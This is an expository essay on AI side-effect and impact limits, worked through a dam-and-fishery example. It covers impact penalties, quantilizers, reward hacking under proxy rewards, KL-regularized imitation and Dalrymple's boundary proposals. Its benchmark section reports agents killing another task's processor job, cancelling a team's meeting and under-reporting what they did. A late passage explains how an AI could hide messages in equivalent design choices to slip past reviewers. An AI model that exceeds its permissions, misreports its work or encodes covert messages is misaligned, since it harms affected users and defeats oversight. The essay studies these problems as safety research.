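Even a shorter averaging period can hide harmful changes in flow. If the controller can move the gates every minute, it can release at a rate of 2 for 45 minutes of each hour and 34 for the other 15, which keeps the hourly mean at exactly 10. A limit on each minute's flow would rule this out, but it might also rule out the harmless ripples that the old operator made whenever he adjusted a gate. The right period depends on how long the spawning beds can go without water, so whoever sets the default needs to know something about the harm it is supposed to prevent, even though the default doesn't name that harm.

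### Billions of coarse variables

Armstrong and Levinstein hoped to avoid such choices by measuring nearly everything, roughly. They propose to describe each possible world w by a list V<sub>w</sub> of millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds with the same list count as the same. Writing X for the event that the AI starts and ¬X for the event that it doesn't, one of their penalties is

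R = max<sub>w</sub> |P(V<sub>w</sub> | X) − P(V<sub>w</sub> | ¬X)|

The penalty compares probabilities because small acts have large, unpredictable consequences. In one example, an AI serves a voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and the voter's whim then decides an election. The choice of breakfast changes the outcome, but nobody could have predicted how, so the act should count as low impact.

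The variables don't need careful definitions, because the method relies on having many of them. Armstrong and Levinstein had in mind an AI strong enough to take over the world, which could hardly do so without disturbing many of these variables. The formula can miss the loss of a single fishery, even if the fishery is on the list. Suppose there are 20 other variables, each equally likely to be high or low whatever the AI does. They divide the possible worlds into about a million equally likely combinations. If the AI is certain to kill a fishery that would otherwise survive, the probability of each combination with live fish falls from about one in a million to 0, and the probability of each combination with dead fish rises by the same amount. No single difference exceeds one in a million, so R, which is the largest difference, is almost 0. Adding the differences and halving the total would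 catch the loss, because the result is 1, the highest possible value. Armstrong and Levinstein offered the maximum only as one possibility and said that softer versions might work.

Armstrong and Levinstein also sketched a measure based on interests instead of physical quantities. It uses a large set of utility functions, each a way of scoring how good the world is. Impact is low if learning whether the AI started would make little difference to the expected score on any of them. Because the penalty depends on the worst case, ruining one interest is enough to make it large. The difficulty is making sure the set includes the right interests, which they suggest an AI might choose.

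### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, also uses many goals, but it measures how well the agent itself could pursue them. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, define the agent's reward as

R<sub>AUP</sub>(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> |Q*<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − Q*<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)|

where R is the reward for the task, ∅ is doing nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty, as β did above. The sum runs over n auxiliary goals, which can be arbitrary. Q*<sub>i</sub>(s, a) is the most the agent could achieve on goal i if it took action a now and then did its best for that goal.

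At the dam, for example, the two auxiliary goals could be a full reservoir and an empty one, each scored by the water level an hour from now. The gates stand at 10 and the controller opens them to 34. The level ends up 24 units lower than if the gates had stayed at 10, so one score falls by 24, the other rises by 24, and the average absolute change is 24. If the controller leaves the gates at 34 in the following hour, that counts as doing nothing, so the penalty is 0.

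This is meant to cover things that nobody listed. Turner and colleagues assume that the designers have a true objective, which includes everything they failed to write down. A factory robot that breaks a conveyor belt makes that objective harder to achieve, along with many other goals that need a working belt. If the robot remains able to pursue a wide range of goals, it can probably still pursue the true one once somebody corrects its instructions, even if the original instructions never mentioned the belt.

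This argument works best for things that the agent would need for other goals. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that AUP protects the agent's own options and not other people's. Killing the fish at the dam, for example, leaves the controller just as able to fill or empty the reservoir. Turner and colleagues mention that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary goals don't reflect. A developer could add a goal that needs live fish, but only if they had already thought of the fish. Even then, the formula takes an average, so if one goal in a hundred lost 50 points and the others lost none, the change would count as half a point.

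Turner and colleagues tested AUP in SafeLife, a game whose cells live or die according to their neighbors. Its developers, Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, had written in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that impact measures needed more research before they could handle large, changing environments. In Turner and colleagues' tasks, the agent earns reward for building gray patterns or removing red cells. The reward ignores the fragile green patterns in the agent's way. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with those that would have been there without the agent.

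The AUP agents had a single auxiliary goal, which came from a small neural network that learned to compress images of random play. Nobody told it about green cells. The comparison was with agents that PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone:

| Task | Reward, compared with PPO | Side effects, as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | higher | 28% |
| Build among more green cells | lower | 63% |
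| Build while new yellow cells keep appearing | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | about equal | about 75% |

This was an advance on gridworlds, which have dozens of states, while SafeLife has billions. But the gains were uneven. When Turner and colleagues compared different settings on the first task, the default settings left just over half of PPO's side effects instead of 28%. A crude penalty on any difference from the starting state prevented more damage than AUP on two of the four tasks, though with somewhat less reward. It failed where yellow cells kept appearing, because agents wandered about and usually earned nothing. AUP agents stopped moving when λ was too high.

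In SafeLife, AUP worked well with one auxiliary goal and poorly with more than two, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. This is the most puzzling result, because if AUP protects unlisted things by preserving many different abilities, more goals should protect more, as they did in earlier toy worlds. Turner and colleagues suspect that one goal is enough because destroying patterns makes almost any goal harder to achieve. That may be right about SafeLife, where the agent needs to get past the same cells that it damages, but it is less reassuring for a river, where the damage is miles away from anything the controller uses.

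### The size of a change and the harm it does

All these measures treat a large change as worse than a small one. Lindner and colleagues show how this can go wrong with the example of a chemical plant whose AI controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The controller therefore prefers a reaction that produces little waste, even if most of that waste is toxic, to one that gives off a lot of harmless oxygen. Raising the penalty doesn't help, since it only brings the plant closer to shutting down. At the dam, releases of 2 and 18 units are both 8 units from normal, but only the smaller one dries out the spawning beds.

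The same measures also discourage unexpected benefits. If the plant's controller found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage it from using it. A designer can weight effects differently, which AUP allows through the choice of auxiliary goals. But the designer must then specify which effects are good and which are bad, and the default was supposed to make that unnecessary.

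Lindner and colleagues also worry about environments where small causes have large effects. If moving a robot's arm eventually changes the weather, then every action takes the world far from the baseline. Either the agent does nothing, or the designer lowers the penalty until it no longer prevents real damage. The problem gets worse with more capable agents, which can foresee more of the differences. Comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein proposed, should help, since weather that is equally unpredictable with and without the agent would cancel out. In 2021 Lindner and colleagues knew of no one who had turned the idea into a working method. That would be easier in a guaranteed-safe system, because its world model already produces probability distributions.

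Their critique relies on examples rather than experiments, but the examples are hard to dismiss, and most of them apply to the dam with little change. One of their suggestions would also help with the dam. The developer could treat a large deviation as a signal to ask a person, instead of penalizing the agent for it. Somebody who might remember the fish would then review the new schedule, which has a deviation of 12.

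### Unrequested changes by current agents

The experiments above date from 2018 and 2020. Agents built on language models now edit files, send email and run programs, and researchers have begun to count the unrequested changes these agents make. The agents have neither an impact penalty nor a proof, so the counts show what happens without an enforced limit.

In *ClashBench*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) set up 268 conflicts in which a new task needs something that an existing task is using, such as a file lock, a graphics processor or a meeting room. They first ran each case to check that the existing task blocked the new one and that the new one succeeded when the resource was free. They then gave the new tasks to 17 models through three programs that connect models to tools, testing 30 combinations of model and program. Separate automatic checks tested whether the new task succeeded and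 whether the existing one was still working properly. Nobody had told the agents who owned the existing task or that they might disturb it.

In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its task and the existing task failed. The rate ranged from 25.2% to 61.2% across combinations. In one case, GPT-5.5 had to start a training job, found the processor busy, killed the program that was using it and reported only that training was under way. In another, Qwen3.8-Max canceled a team's recurring meeting to free a room for a client. The agents explicitly recognized the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and in more than two thirds of those they deliberately interfered anyway.

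Xie and colleagues also tried adding one sentence that asked the agent to avoid affecting existing processes or workloads, which amounts to a low-impact constraint in plain English. The rate fell only to 38.2%. Such an instruction works like a penalty of unknown size, which may or may not be large enough to change what the agent does. Xie and colleagues recommend restricted privileges and isolation between tasks, which are hard limits. Their figures come from a stress test full of deliberate conflicts, and most cases had a single run per setting, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents break things in ordinary use.

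Rates are lower for ordinary office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports on 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the user has authorized, and a program compares the agent's actual changes with that list. Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs contained at least one unauthorized change. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, such as one to forward "the" email when two had the same subject. In 38.8% of those runs, the agent made a change before asking which was meant, although its instructions were to ask.

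Like the count at the dam, this one depends on the measure. For the same agent behavior, the 15.2% becomes 13.3% if extra changes to an item the user had authorized the agent to change don't count, and 7.6% if only changes visible outside the workspace count. The list also records permission rather than harm, so an unauthorized but helpful comment on an internal ticket counts as a violation, while a damaging email that the user requested does not. Telling three of the models to stop and ask before certain changes reduced violations by 52% to 71%, but also lowered task completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points.

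Such lists are feasible because an office program records every change that an agent makes to it. Agents that click through websites like a person are harder to check. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that nobody can foresee every unrequested purchase or subscription when writing the criteria for a task. Its checker therefore separately reviews everything the agent did for side effects. This review can find an extra item in a shopping cart because the item appears on the screen.

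## Keeping behavior close to what is already trusted

The old operator ran the dam for years and the fish survived. That record is evidence about every harm his water releases might have caused, including the ones nobody listed. A developer can use that evidence by limiting how far the controller's behavior departs from the operator's, rather than how far the river departs from some earlier state.

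The limit can be a ratio. In a given situation, let τ(a) be the probability that the trusted operator takes action a, and π(a) the probability that the controller takes it. Suppose no action is more than k times as likely under the controller, so π(a) ≤ k·τ(a) for every a. Let C(a) be any cost that is never negative. Then

E<sub>π</sub>[C] = Σ<sub>a</sub> π(a)C(a) ≤ Σ<sub>a</sub> k·τ(a)C(a) = k·E<sub>τ</sub>[C]

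so the controller's expected cost is at most k times the operator's. This holds whatever C measures: dead fish, lost land, or something nobody has thought of. A verifier can check the ratio without a world model, because it needs only the two sets of probabilities. And if the operator never takes an action, τ(a) is 0 and the controller may not take it either, however large k is. That rules out a release of 34 units.

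The bound is weaker when the operator's choices are riskier. If his choice of release has a 1% chance of killing the fish, k = 10 allows the AI's choice up to a 10% chance.

It also assumes that an action does the same damage whoever chooses it. Suppose the operator released 12 units only after walking along the bank and seeing no spawning fish, and the logs show that release in a fifth of all hours. A controller that releases 12 units equally often, but without checking for fish, matches the logs and still kills fish that the operator would have spared. To get the guarantee, the developer would have to compare the controller's choices with the operator's given everything the operator saw, which the logs don't record.

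### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this bound in a method for choosing actions, which she presented at a workshop in 2016. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a distribution of trusted actions, such as those a person might take, each weighted by how likely that person is to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction q. Actions in that fraction become up to 1/q times as likely as before and the rest are never chosen, so k is 1/q. If q is 0.1 and the trusted distribution carries a risk of 1 in 10,000 per decision, the quantilizer's risk is at most 1 in 1,000.

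At q = 1 a quantilizer imitates the operator. As q approaches 0, it picks the most profitable action that he might conceivably take. A comment on *Explained simply: quantilizers* recommends an approximation that takes little compute, which is to draw N trusted actions and take the best. An action a can be chosen only if it is among the N, which has probability at most N·τ(a), so here k is N.

MIRI also contrasts quantilizers with agents that look for any plan that is good enough. Such an agent might build a maximizer to do the work, since the result would be good enough. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if the trusted person would almost never do it.

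Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, restates Taylor's two main theorems. One is the bound, and the other is that quantilizers are optimal if all we know about the unlisted costs is a limit on their average under the trusted distribution, meaning that no other method offers a better guarantee. A method that gives any probability to an action outside that distribution has no guarantee, because the unlisted cost of that action could be anything.

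A quantilizer's guarantee can fail if costs can be negative, meaning that some actions have hidden benefits. Suppose half of the operator's releases help the fish by 100 points and the other half, which earn more, harm them by 100. His average effect is 0. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 makes only the harmful releases, so its average effect is −100, even though the guarantee would limit the harm to twice the operator's average, which is 0. Carey extends the guarantee to such cases by subtracting an allowance of c(1 − q)/q, where c is the largest possible hidden benefit. Here the allowance is 100, which exactly covers the harm. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

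Carey also ran experiments on three games with misleading rewards. A car that had to reach a finish line earned reward for being far to the right, a hopping robot earned it for leaning forward, and a pinball player could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents that maximized the reward exploited it in all three games, and they did worse at what the designer actually wanted than quantilizers trained on recorded human play. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. That doesn't fit the theory very well, because pinball was the only game in which the guarantee applied. Carey notes that the quantilizers had only samples of human play, which they copied imperfectly.

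### From single decisions to plans

Risk adds up over a controller's many decisions. If the operator runs a risk of 1 in 10,000 on each of 100 decisions, the expected number of harms is 0.01, and the bound for a controller with k = 10 is 0.1. This bound holds if each decision causes harm independently of the others, and if the operator's risk would be no higher than 1 in 10,000 in any situation the controller's earlier decisions have led to. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to repeated decisions, assuming that harms are independent, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the policy.

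Damage at a dam often builds up over many decisions. Suppose the operator chose each hour's release at random from 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 units, all equally likely, and that more water means more revenue. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 releases 12 units every hour. Each choice is 5 times as likely as it was under the operator, which is within the quantilizer's limit of 1/q, but a whole day of them is 5<sup>24</sup> times as likely, or about 60 quadrillion. With an inflow of 10 units an hour, the reservoir loses 2 units an hour, and its 500 units are gone in just over ten days. The operator would almost certainly never have emptied it.

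The remedy is to treat a whole plan as one action, as Carey does with his games. If each plan covers a day, the quantilizer picks from the best fifth of the operator's days, which average about 10.4 units an hour, and no day's schedule becomes more than 5 times as likely as it was under the operator. This is much safer than 12 units an hour, but much less profitable. The ratios still multiply from one day to the next, so the plan has to last at least as long as the harm takes to develop. The developer can't choose that length, or the averaging period for the flow, without knowing something about the harm.

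### Comparing the situations that two policies reach

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bounds the unlisted harm differently. It starts from a proxy, a measurable reward that stands in for what the designer wants. In one example, a traffic simulator, a few automated cars influence the flow of human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as everyone drives normally. But automated cars that maximize it learn to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic speeds up while the drivers behind them never arrive.

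Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, a positive number, across the situations and actions that occur under a trusted base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy that optimizes such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Let G be a policy's gain in true reward over the base policy and G′ its gain in the proxy, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. They prove that

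G ≥ (1/r) · (G′ − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

where χ² measures how different the two policies are in the situations they reach and the actions they take there. To calculate it, divide how often the new policy visits each combination of situation and action by how often the base policy does, average this ratio over the new policy's visits, and subtract 1. If no combination becomes more than k times as frequent, χ² is at most k − 1.

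For the controller that always releases 12 units, χ² is 4 if we count only release rates, and the gain in the proxy is about 1.41. If r is 0.8, the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.27. If r is 0.6, the lower limit is −0.31, so the controller might do worse than the operator. If the description of the situation includes the reservoir level, the controller soon reaches levels that never occurred under the operator, which a comparison of actions alone would not show. The theorem then no longer applies, because it requires a policy to stay within what the base policy visits.

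Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulator of diabetes patients, where the proxy reward included the cost of insulin. A policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step left patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. They also proved that almost no measure of how close two policies' actions are can guarantee a limit on the loss of true reward.

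They tested both kinds of closeness in five environments. Besides traffic and diabetes, these were a pandemic simulator whose proxy ignored the political cost of lockdowns, a toy garden where a robot could make all the tomatoes look watered by standing in a sprinkler, and a language model trained against a weak model of human preferences. These are the true rewards, with the best variant of each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands:

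| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy, with actions kept close | Proxy, with situations kept close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | equivalent |

In every case, optimizing the proxy alone was disastrous, and staying close to the base policy prevented this. The advantage of comparing situations is large for glucose and small for traffic. The figures are too favorable to all the methods, though, because each one uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, much as in Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds. The theorem suggests a strength, but it depends on r, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward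 Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

The theorem allows for a true reward that nobody has written down, but that reward must depend only on the recorded situation and action. The fishery may not meet this condition, because fish survival depends on the flow over many hours. If the record holds only the current release, a controller could make the usual releases in a harmful order without changing χ².

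### A mentor and respect for precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that can ask for help. It has a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe, and who chooses the action whenever the agent asks. The agent assigns probabilities to many world models and updates them as it learns. At each step it does the following:

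1. It takes the most probable models until together they hold more than a fraction β of its belief, say 95%.
2. It finds the policy with the best worst case, meaning the highest expected reward under whichever of these models is least favorable to it.
3. It estimates what the mentor would achieve, using a world model and a model of the mentor drawn at random from its beliefs. If the estimate beats its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if its own worst case is 0, the mentor chooses.

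Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. If E is such an event, the probability that the agent is never the first to cause it is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c<sub>E</sub> · w(μ))

where w(μ) is the agent's initial belief in the true world model μ, and c<sub>E</sub> compares this with its belief in a certain rival. The rival model is identical to μ until E happens, after which all reward stops forever. Until then, both models make the same predictions, so no observation can favor one over the other. If β is close enough to 1, the rival stays among the models that the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst case of 0, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. If w(μ) is 0.01 and c<sub>E</sub> is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 0.9999999.

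Nobody has to describe or even think of E. The mentor doesn't have to recognize it either, which is an advantage over having a person approve each plan. Cohen and Hutter point out that we might trust someone never to accidentally cause a complicated disaster without trusting them to spot one in someone else's plan.

The theorem's assumptions are strong, however. The true world must be among the agent's models, and actual rewards must always exceed some positive amount. Some program must also be able to recognize E from the record of actions and observations within a set amount of computation. Fish deaths that no sensor observes may not qualify. A release above 12 units does, because the record includes the agent's actions, so the theorem could protect the fishery by covering such releases. Cohen and Hutter say the agent is an idealization that nobody could run except with very simple sets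 of models.

In the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help approaches 0. It can still act differently from the mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails with a fair coin, and heads gives twice as much reward. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β. So it can do familiar things more often than the mentor did, as long as doing so isn't itself an unprecedented event.

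The theorem also stops covering an event once it has happened. If the operator once releases 34 units in an emergency, the theorem no longer covers "a release above 12 units". It may still cover "34 units on three days in a row", but that event takes a longer description, so c<sub>E</sub> is probably smaller and the guarantee weaker.

### Learned imitations of a trusted policy

Developers rarely have the trusted policy itself, so they train a model to imitate records of it. Many companies fine-tune language models this way, rewarding good answers while penalizing distance from a base model that learned to predict text. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, the average of ln(π(a)/β(a)) over the new policy's actions, where β(a) now stands for the base model's probability of action a. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this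 method stops being reliable once the agent is capable enough.

Their argument starts from the imitator's uncertainty about what the operator would never do. The operator never releases 34 units, but an imitator trained on 10,000 hours of logs can't be certain of that, and might reasonably give such a release a probability of 1 in 10,000. If a controller always takes an action to which the imitator gives probability p, its KL divergence from the imitator is ln(1/p). Here that is about 9.2, so a controller with a KL limit of 9.3 can release 34 units with certainty. Its divergence from the operator is infinite, because the operator's probability of releasing 34 units is zero.

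The problem is worst in new situations, where the records are least informative. Cohen and colleagues prove that if something unprecedented happens, some policy with nearly the highest possible reward stays close to an ideal Bayesian imitator. How close depends on how short a program can describe the reward, the event and a few other quantities, not on how safely the demonstrator behaved. More records help only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and they do so extremely slowly. In a novel situation, the 2020 agent becomes cautious because it assumes the worst, whereas an imitator that represents its uncertainty accurately must treat almost any action by the operator as possible.

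In their experiment, an agent played a teacher and earned reward when a student, played by the openly available language model Mixtral, replied in a positive tone. Unmodified Mixtral was also the base policy, and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 for each conversation. With a budget of 20, the agent used much of it early to establish a pattern in which neither side said anything. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and continuing the silence used almost none of the remaining budget. With a budget of 10, the agent established this pattern only some of the time. Another language model judged the base model's teaching better than the agent's in 85% of comparisons at a budget of 10 and 89% at a budget of 20.

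A divergence budget of 10 is enough for the agent to always do something that would otherwise happen in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep responding to a student with silence, so the agent was probably further from human teachers than from the model that imitates them. The effect was no weaker in longer conversations with the same total budget. The researchers advise developers to monitor the total divergence rather than the average per word.

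This is modest evidence for such a large claim, because a silent teacher is not a catastrophe, and Cohen and colleagues say that both the base model and the training were too weak to test the theorem directly. I expect the objection to matter less for a hard ratio than for a KL budget, and the dam example makes this easy to check.

With k = 10, a controller may release 34 units at most 10 times as often as the imitator would, or in one hour in 1,000. A χ² limit of 9 allows this in about 3% of hours, and a KL budget of 9.3 allows it in every hour. The operator never releases that much, but none of these limits rules it out. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a similar problem with quantilizers that draw on a learned model. They lose the guarantee relative to real human actions, and picking the most effective actions may favor ones that the model learned from deceptive agents.

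Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the operator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give a release of 34 units probabilities of 0, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, the imitator uses 0. As long as the true model is in the set, no action gets more probability than the operator would give it, so an agent that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the operator. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to build this imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. The obvious shortcut is to use a handful of separately trained models, but they are reluctant to recommend it where mistakes could be catastrophic.

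### The 34-unit release and a new drought

All of these methods block the new schedule at the dam if they have the operator's real probabilities, because he never released 2 or 34 units. They block some good decisions for the same reason. Suppose a drought cuts the inflow to 1 unit an hour for five days, which has never happened. The lowest release in the logs is 8 units an hour. At that rate, the reservoir is empty after three days. The river then gets only the inflow of 1 unit an hour, so the spawning beds dry out and the fish die. Releasing 5 units an hour would keep the beds wet for all five days and leave 20 units in the reservoir, but the methods block this because nobody has ever released 5.

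The operator would probably have cut the flow, so a baseline based on his judgment would allow 5 units, even though one based on his logs forbids it. The controller can't infer his judgment from logs that contain no drought, so it has to ask him, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does. This requires keeping someone on staff who knows the river. The controller asks less often as it improves, and by the time the drought comes, the operator may not have set a release for years.

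## Forbidding contact with anything that has not been cleared

A controller that must ask before it releases 5 units in a drought already needs permission for some actions. Some proposals extend this requirement to everything the system could affect, forbidding it to change anything that somebody has not cleared. At the dam, such a rule might let the controller change the reservoir level freely but not the hourly flow below the dam. It would then forbid every change in that flow, from one too small for fish to notice to one that would kill them all.

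To write the rule, a developer has to decide what to protect and what counts as affecting it. Dalrymple gave ambitious answers to both questions in his early plans for verified AI.

### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

In December 2022, Dalrymple outlined a plan that rested partly on what he called the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. "Deontic" means having to do with duties and prohibitions. He suggested that a fairly short list of prohibitions might keep humanity safe, even if it came nowhere near describing a good future. Call one finite course of events in the world model a trajectory. According to the hypothesis, there is a set of features of trajectories that meets these conditions:

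- People can understand the features, and each takes a value in (−∞, 0], so that 0 is the best possible score.
- We can be reasonably confident that if all the features are near 0, existential safety is highly probable, meaning that humanity avoids extinction and comparable disasters.
- Bringing all the features to 0 is feasible with high probability, using technologies that science can reach.

Dalrymple compared this to protecting your hearing, which you can do without understanding music by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. He also thought many properties would be suitable, since a property could demand far less than everything ideal human values would endorse and still rule out killing everyone.

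He had earlier suggested how to combine such features. Each citizen gets one score for how badly anyone has violated their boundaries and another for how far they fall short of basic access to natural resources, and the system's utility is the lowest of all these scores. If one person scores −50 and 999 others score 0, the utility is −50, whereas an average, like the one in attainable utility preservation, would be −0.05.

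The hypothesis is about humanity's survival, so it could be true and still leave the fishery unprotected. It also doesn't remove the need for a baseline. During an initial period when the AI built planetary-scale infrastructure, Dalrymple would have scored only the difference the AI's own actions made to the features.

He argued that if the hypothesis were false, developers would find out before deployment, so the plan would fail harmlessly. That is plausible for the third condition, because a search for a policy that keeps every feature near 0 would find nothing. It is much less plausible for the second, because if the list lacks a feature that matters, a disastrous policy can pass every check, just as the dam's schedule passes whether the river is alive or dead. Dalrymple has since said that his ARIA thesis makes that draft largely outdated, but he continued to work on the features he had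 in mind.

### Boundaries and Markov blankets

He hoped to build many of them from the boundaries of living things. A boundary might be a cell membrane, a person's skin or a national border. Critch (2022) defines a boundary in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* using a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Once you know the variables in the blanket, learning more about one side gives you no further information about the other.

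Critch divides the world into four parts. For a person, they are roughly the following:

- The viscera, V, are everything inside, including the brain.
- The passive boundary, P, carries influence inward, as the eyes and ears do.
- The active boundary, A, carries influence outward, as the hands and voice do.
- The environment, E, is everything else.

Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures the leaks. Infiltration is

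Agg<sub>t</sub> I((V<sub>t+1</sub>, A<sub>t+1</sub>); E<sub>t</sub> | V<sub>t</sub>, A<sub>t</sub>, P<sub>t</sub>)

where I is mutual information and Agg combines the time steps, for instance by averaging them. Suppose you already know a person's internal state, actions and perceptions. Infiltration is how much the surroundings would still tell you about that person's next internal state and next action. Exfiltration is the corresponding leak from the inside out.

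For example, a stranger tosses a coin and shows you the result. The result reaches your brain through your eyes, so P already contains it and the infiltration is 0. If the stranger instead connects the coin to a wire in your brain that switches some neurons on for heads and off for tails, the infiltration is 1 bit. A knife or a virus also gets inside without passing through the senses.

Critch's definition uses only probability and causation, so people with very different values could in principle agree on where a boundary lies. He speculates that this is why norms of respecting boundaries emerge so often among living things.

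However, the measured infiltration can fall to 0 while the stranger has as much control as before. This happens if the wire always switches the neurons on, because the environment then never varies and so carries no information. One critic concluded that the definition must be based on what would happen if someone intervened, rather than how often things actually happen. Others object that a blanket made of fixed regions of space no longer surrounds a grasshopper once it jumps. Scott Garrabrant, who has developed related theories of agents, doubts that boundaries divide neatly into active and passive parts.

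A more important difficulty for unmodeled harm is that Critch's variables describe the whole world in full detail, which no working world model does. A developer can find Markov blankets only among the variables a model contains. The dam's model leaves out fish, so the developer can't use it to find a Markov blanket around them.

Adding the fish would not solve the problem. The new schedule does much of its damage by withholding water for 18 hours a day until the spawning beds dry out, which does not pierce any fish or egg. Critch says a living system survives only if its environment stays hospitable enough, but a duty to keep the river hospitable is far broader than a ban on crossing boundaries.

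Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, accepts that boundaries are not enough. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a written dialogue with Chris Lakin, Dalrymple agreed that he mainly meant boundaries around people, and to some degree those around animals, plants and perhaps institutions. He also agreed that developers would need to specify clean water, clean air and a few other things separately. Protecting the fishery would depend on those separate specifications, and "clean water" would have to mean enough water too.

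### Violence, pandemics and cancer

In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, Kolly and Segerie (2023) report that Dalrymple told them a system that relies on boundaries could work to keep people from dying of violence or pandemics, but probably not of cancer.

A rule against crossing people's boundaries can prevent deaths from bullets and viruses because these come from outside the body. A system could detect a new virus in sewage and filter the air in public buildings without entering anyone's body. But the rule doesn't prevent deaths from cancer, which grows from the patient's own cells. Nothing crosses the boundary from outside, so the patient's boundary score can stay at 0 until death. The rule also forbids surgery to remove the tumor, because the surgeon has to cut through the skin.

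The obvious fix is to allow contact that the affected party consents to. Critch distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it. In his example, two single-celled organisms open their membranes to exchange DNA, and neither violates the other's boundary because each opens up according to its own way of making decisions. Dalrymple says that unless the system recognizes some protocol for consent, an overzealous protector could stop a surgeon from operating, and the patient could do nothing about it. He thinks the theory of such protocols that Critch hopes for would be strictly better than his own version of boundaries, but he doesn't see how to fill in the mathematics.

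The distinction is also less clear than the examples suggest. Asbestos dust comes from outside, so the rule might prevent some cancers after all. A reader of the dialogue asked how much of a toxin counts as a violation, and whether breathing out carbon dioxide is acceptable. Stopping an attack may require grabbing the attacker, whose skin is also a boundary. Taking the lowest score could allow this if a bruised arm scores −1 and a stabbing −50, but someone has to choose those numbers.

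An AI could also cause enormous harm without crossing any boundary. Another critic imagined an AI that runs the whole economy until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops. A defender replied that the AI would be breaking a promise, which amounts to theft. That may be right, but a verifier could use this answer only if the world model represented promises.

### Influence on a mind

Because speech reaches the brain through the ears, an honest lecture and a skilled manipulation can both have an infiltration of 0 by Critch's measure. A critic of guaranteed-safe AI raised this problem with Dalrymple, arguing that boundaries don't help to allow the mental influences we want while excluding those we don't. The critic asked what specification would let an AI radically change someone's ideas without letting it drive them insane, and expected that writing an adequate one would be nearly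 as hard as specifying human values in full.

Dalrymple proposed a way to avoid having to draw the line. Until someone solves the larger problem, he replied, very capable systems should influence people's minds only by achieving goals agreed in advance. For example, an AI might design a cheaper power station, and people might change their plans once their bills fell, but the AI could not chat with them about how to live. He accepted that this rules out general-purpose chatbots at that level of capability, but thought narrow uses with agreed specifications could still bring world-changing economic growth.

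The critic was not reassured, because a malicious superintelligence could still manipulate people indirectly. Dalrymple had already mentioned one way it could do so, by hiding messages in irrelevant details of its engineering designs. If a design has 1,000 places where either of two bolts would work equally well, the choice of bolts can encode 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 letters. A proof that the structure will stand does not rule out such a message, because the proof holds whichever bolts are chosen.

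Dalrymple's remedy was a GFlowNet objective, which trains a system to sample designs in proportion to their merit instead of searching for a single best one. If equally good arrangements of bolts are equally likely, the choice among them carries no message from the AI. He expected this training to penalize complicated designs and heavily biased choices, and wanted to fund an experiment to test it by the end of 2025.

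The critic answered that an AI can also manipulate by leaving information out, and that blocking one route does not ensure that the others are blocked. The critic granted that indirect manipulation is probably very hard without much added complexity, but said that such capable systems could probably do many very hard things.

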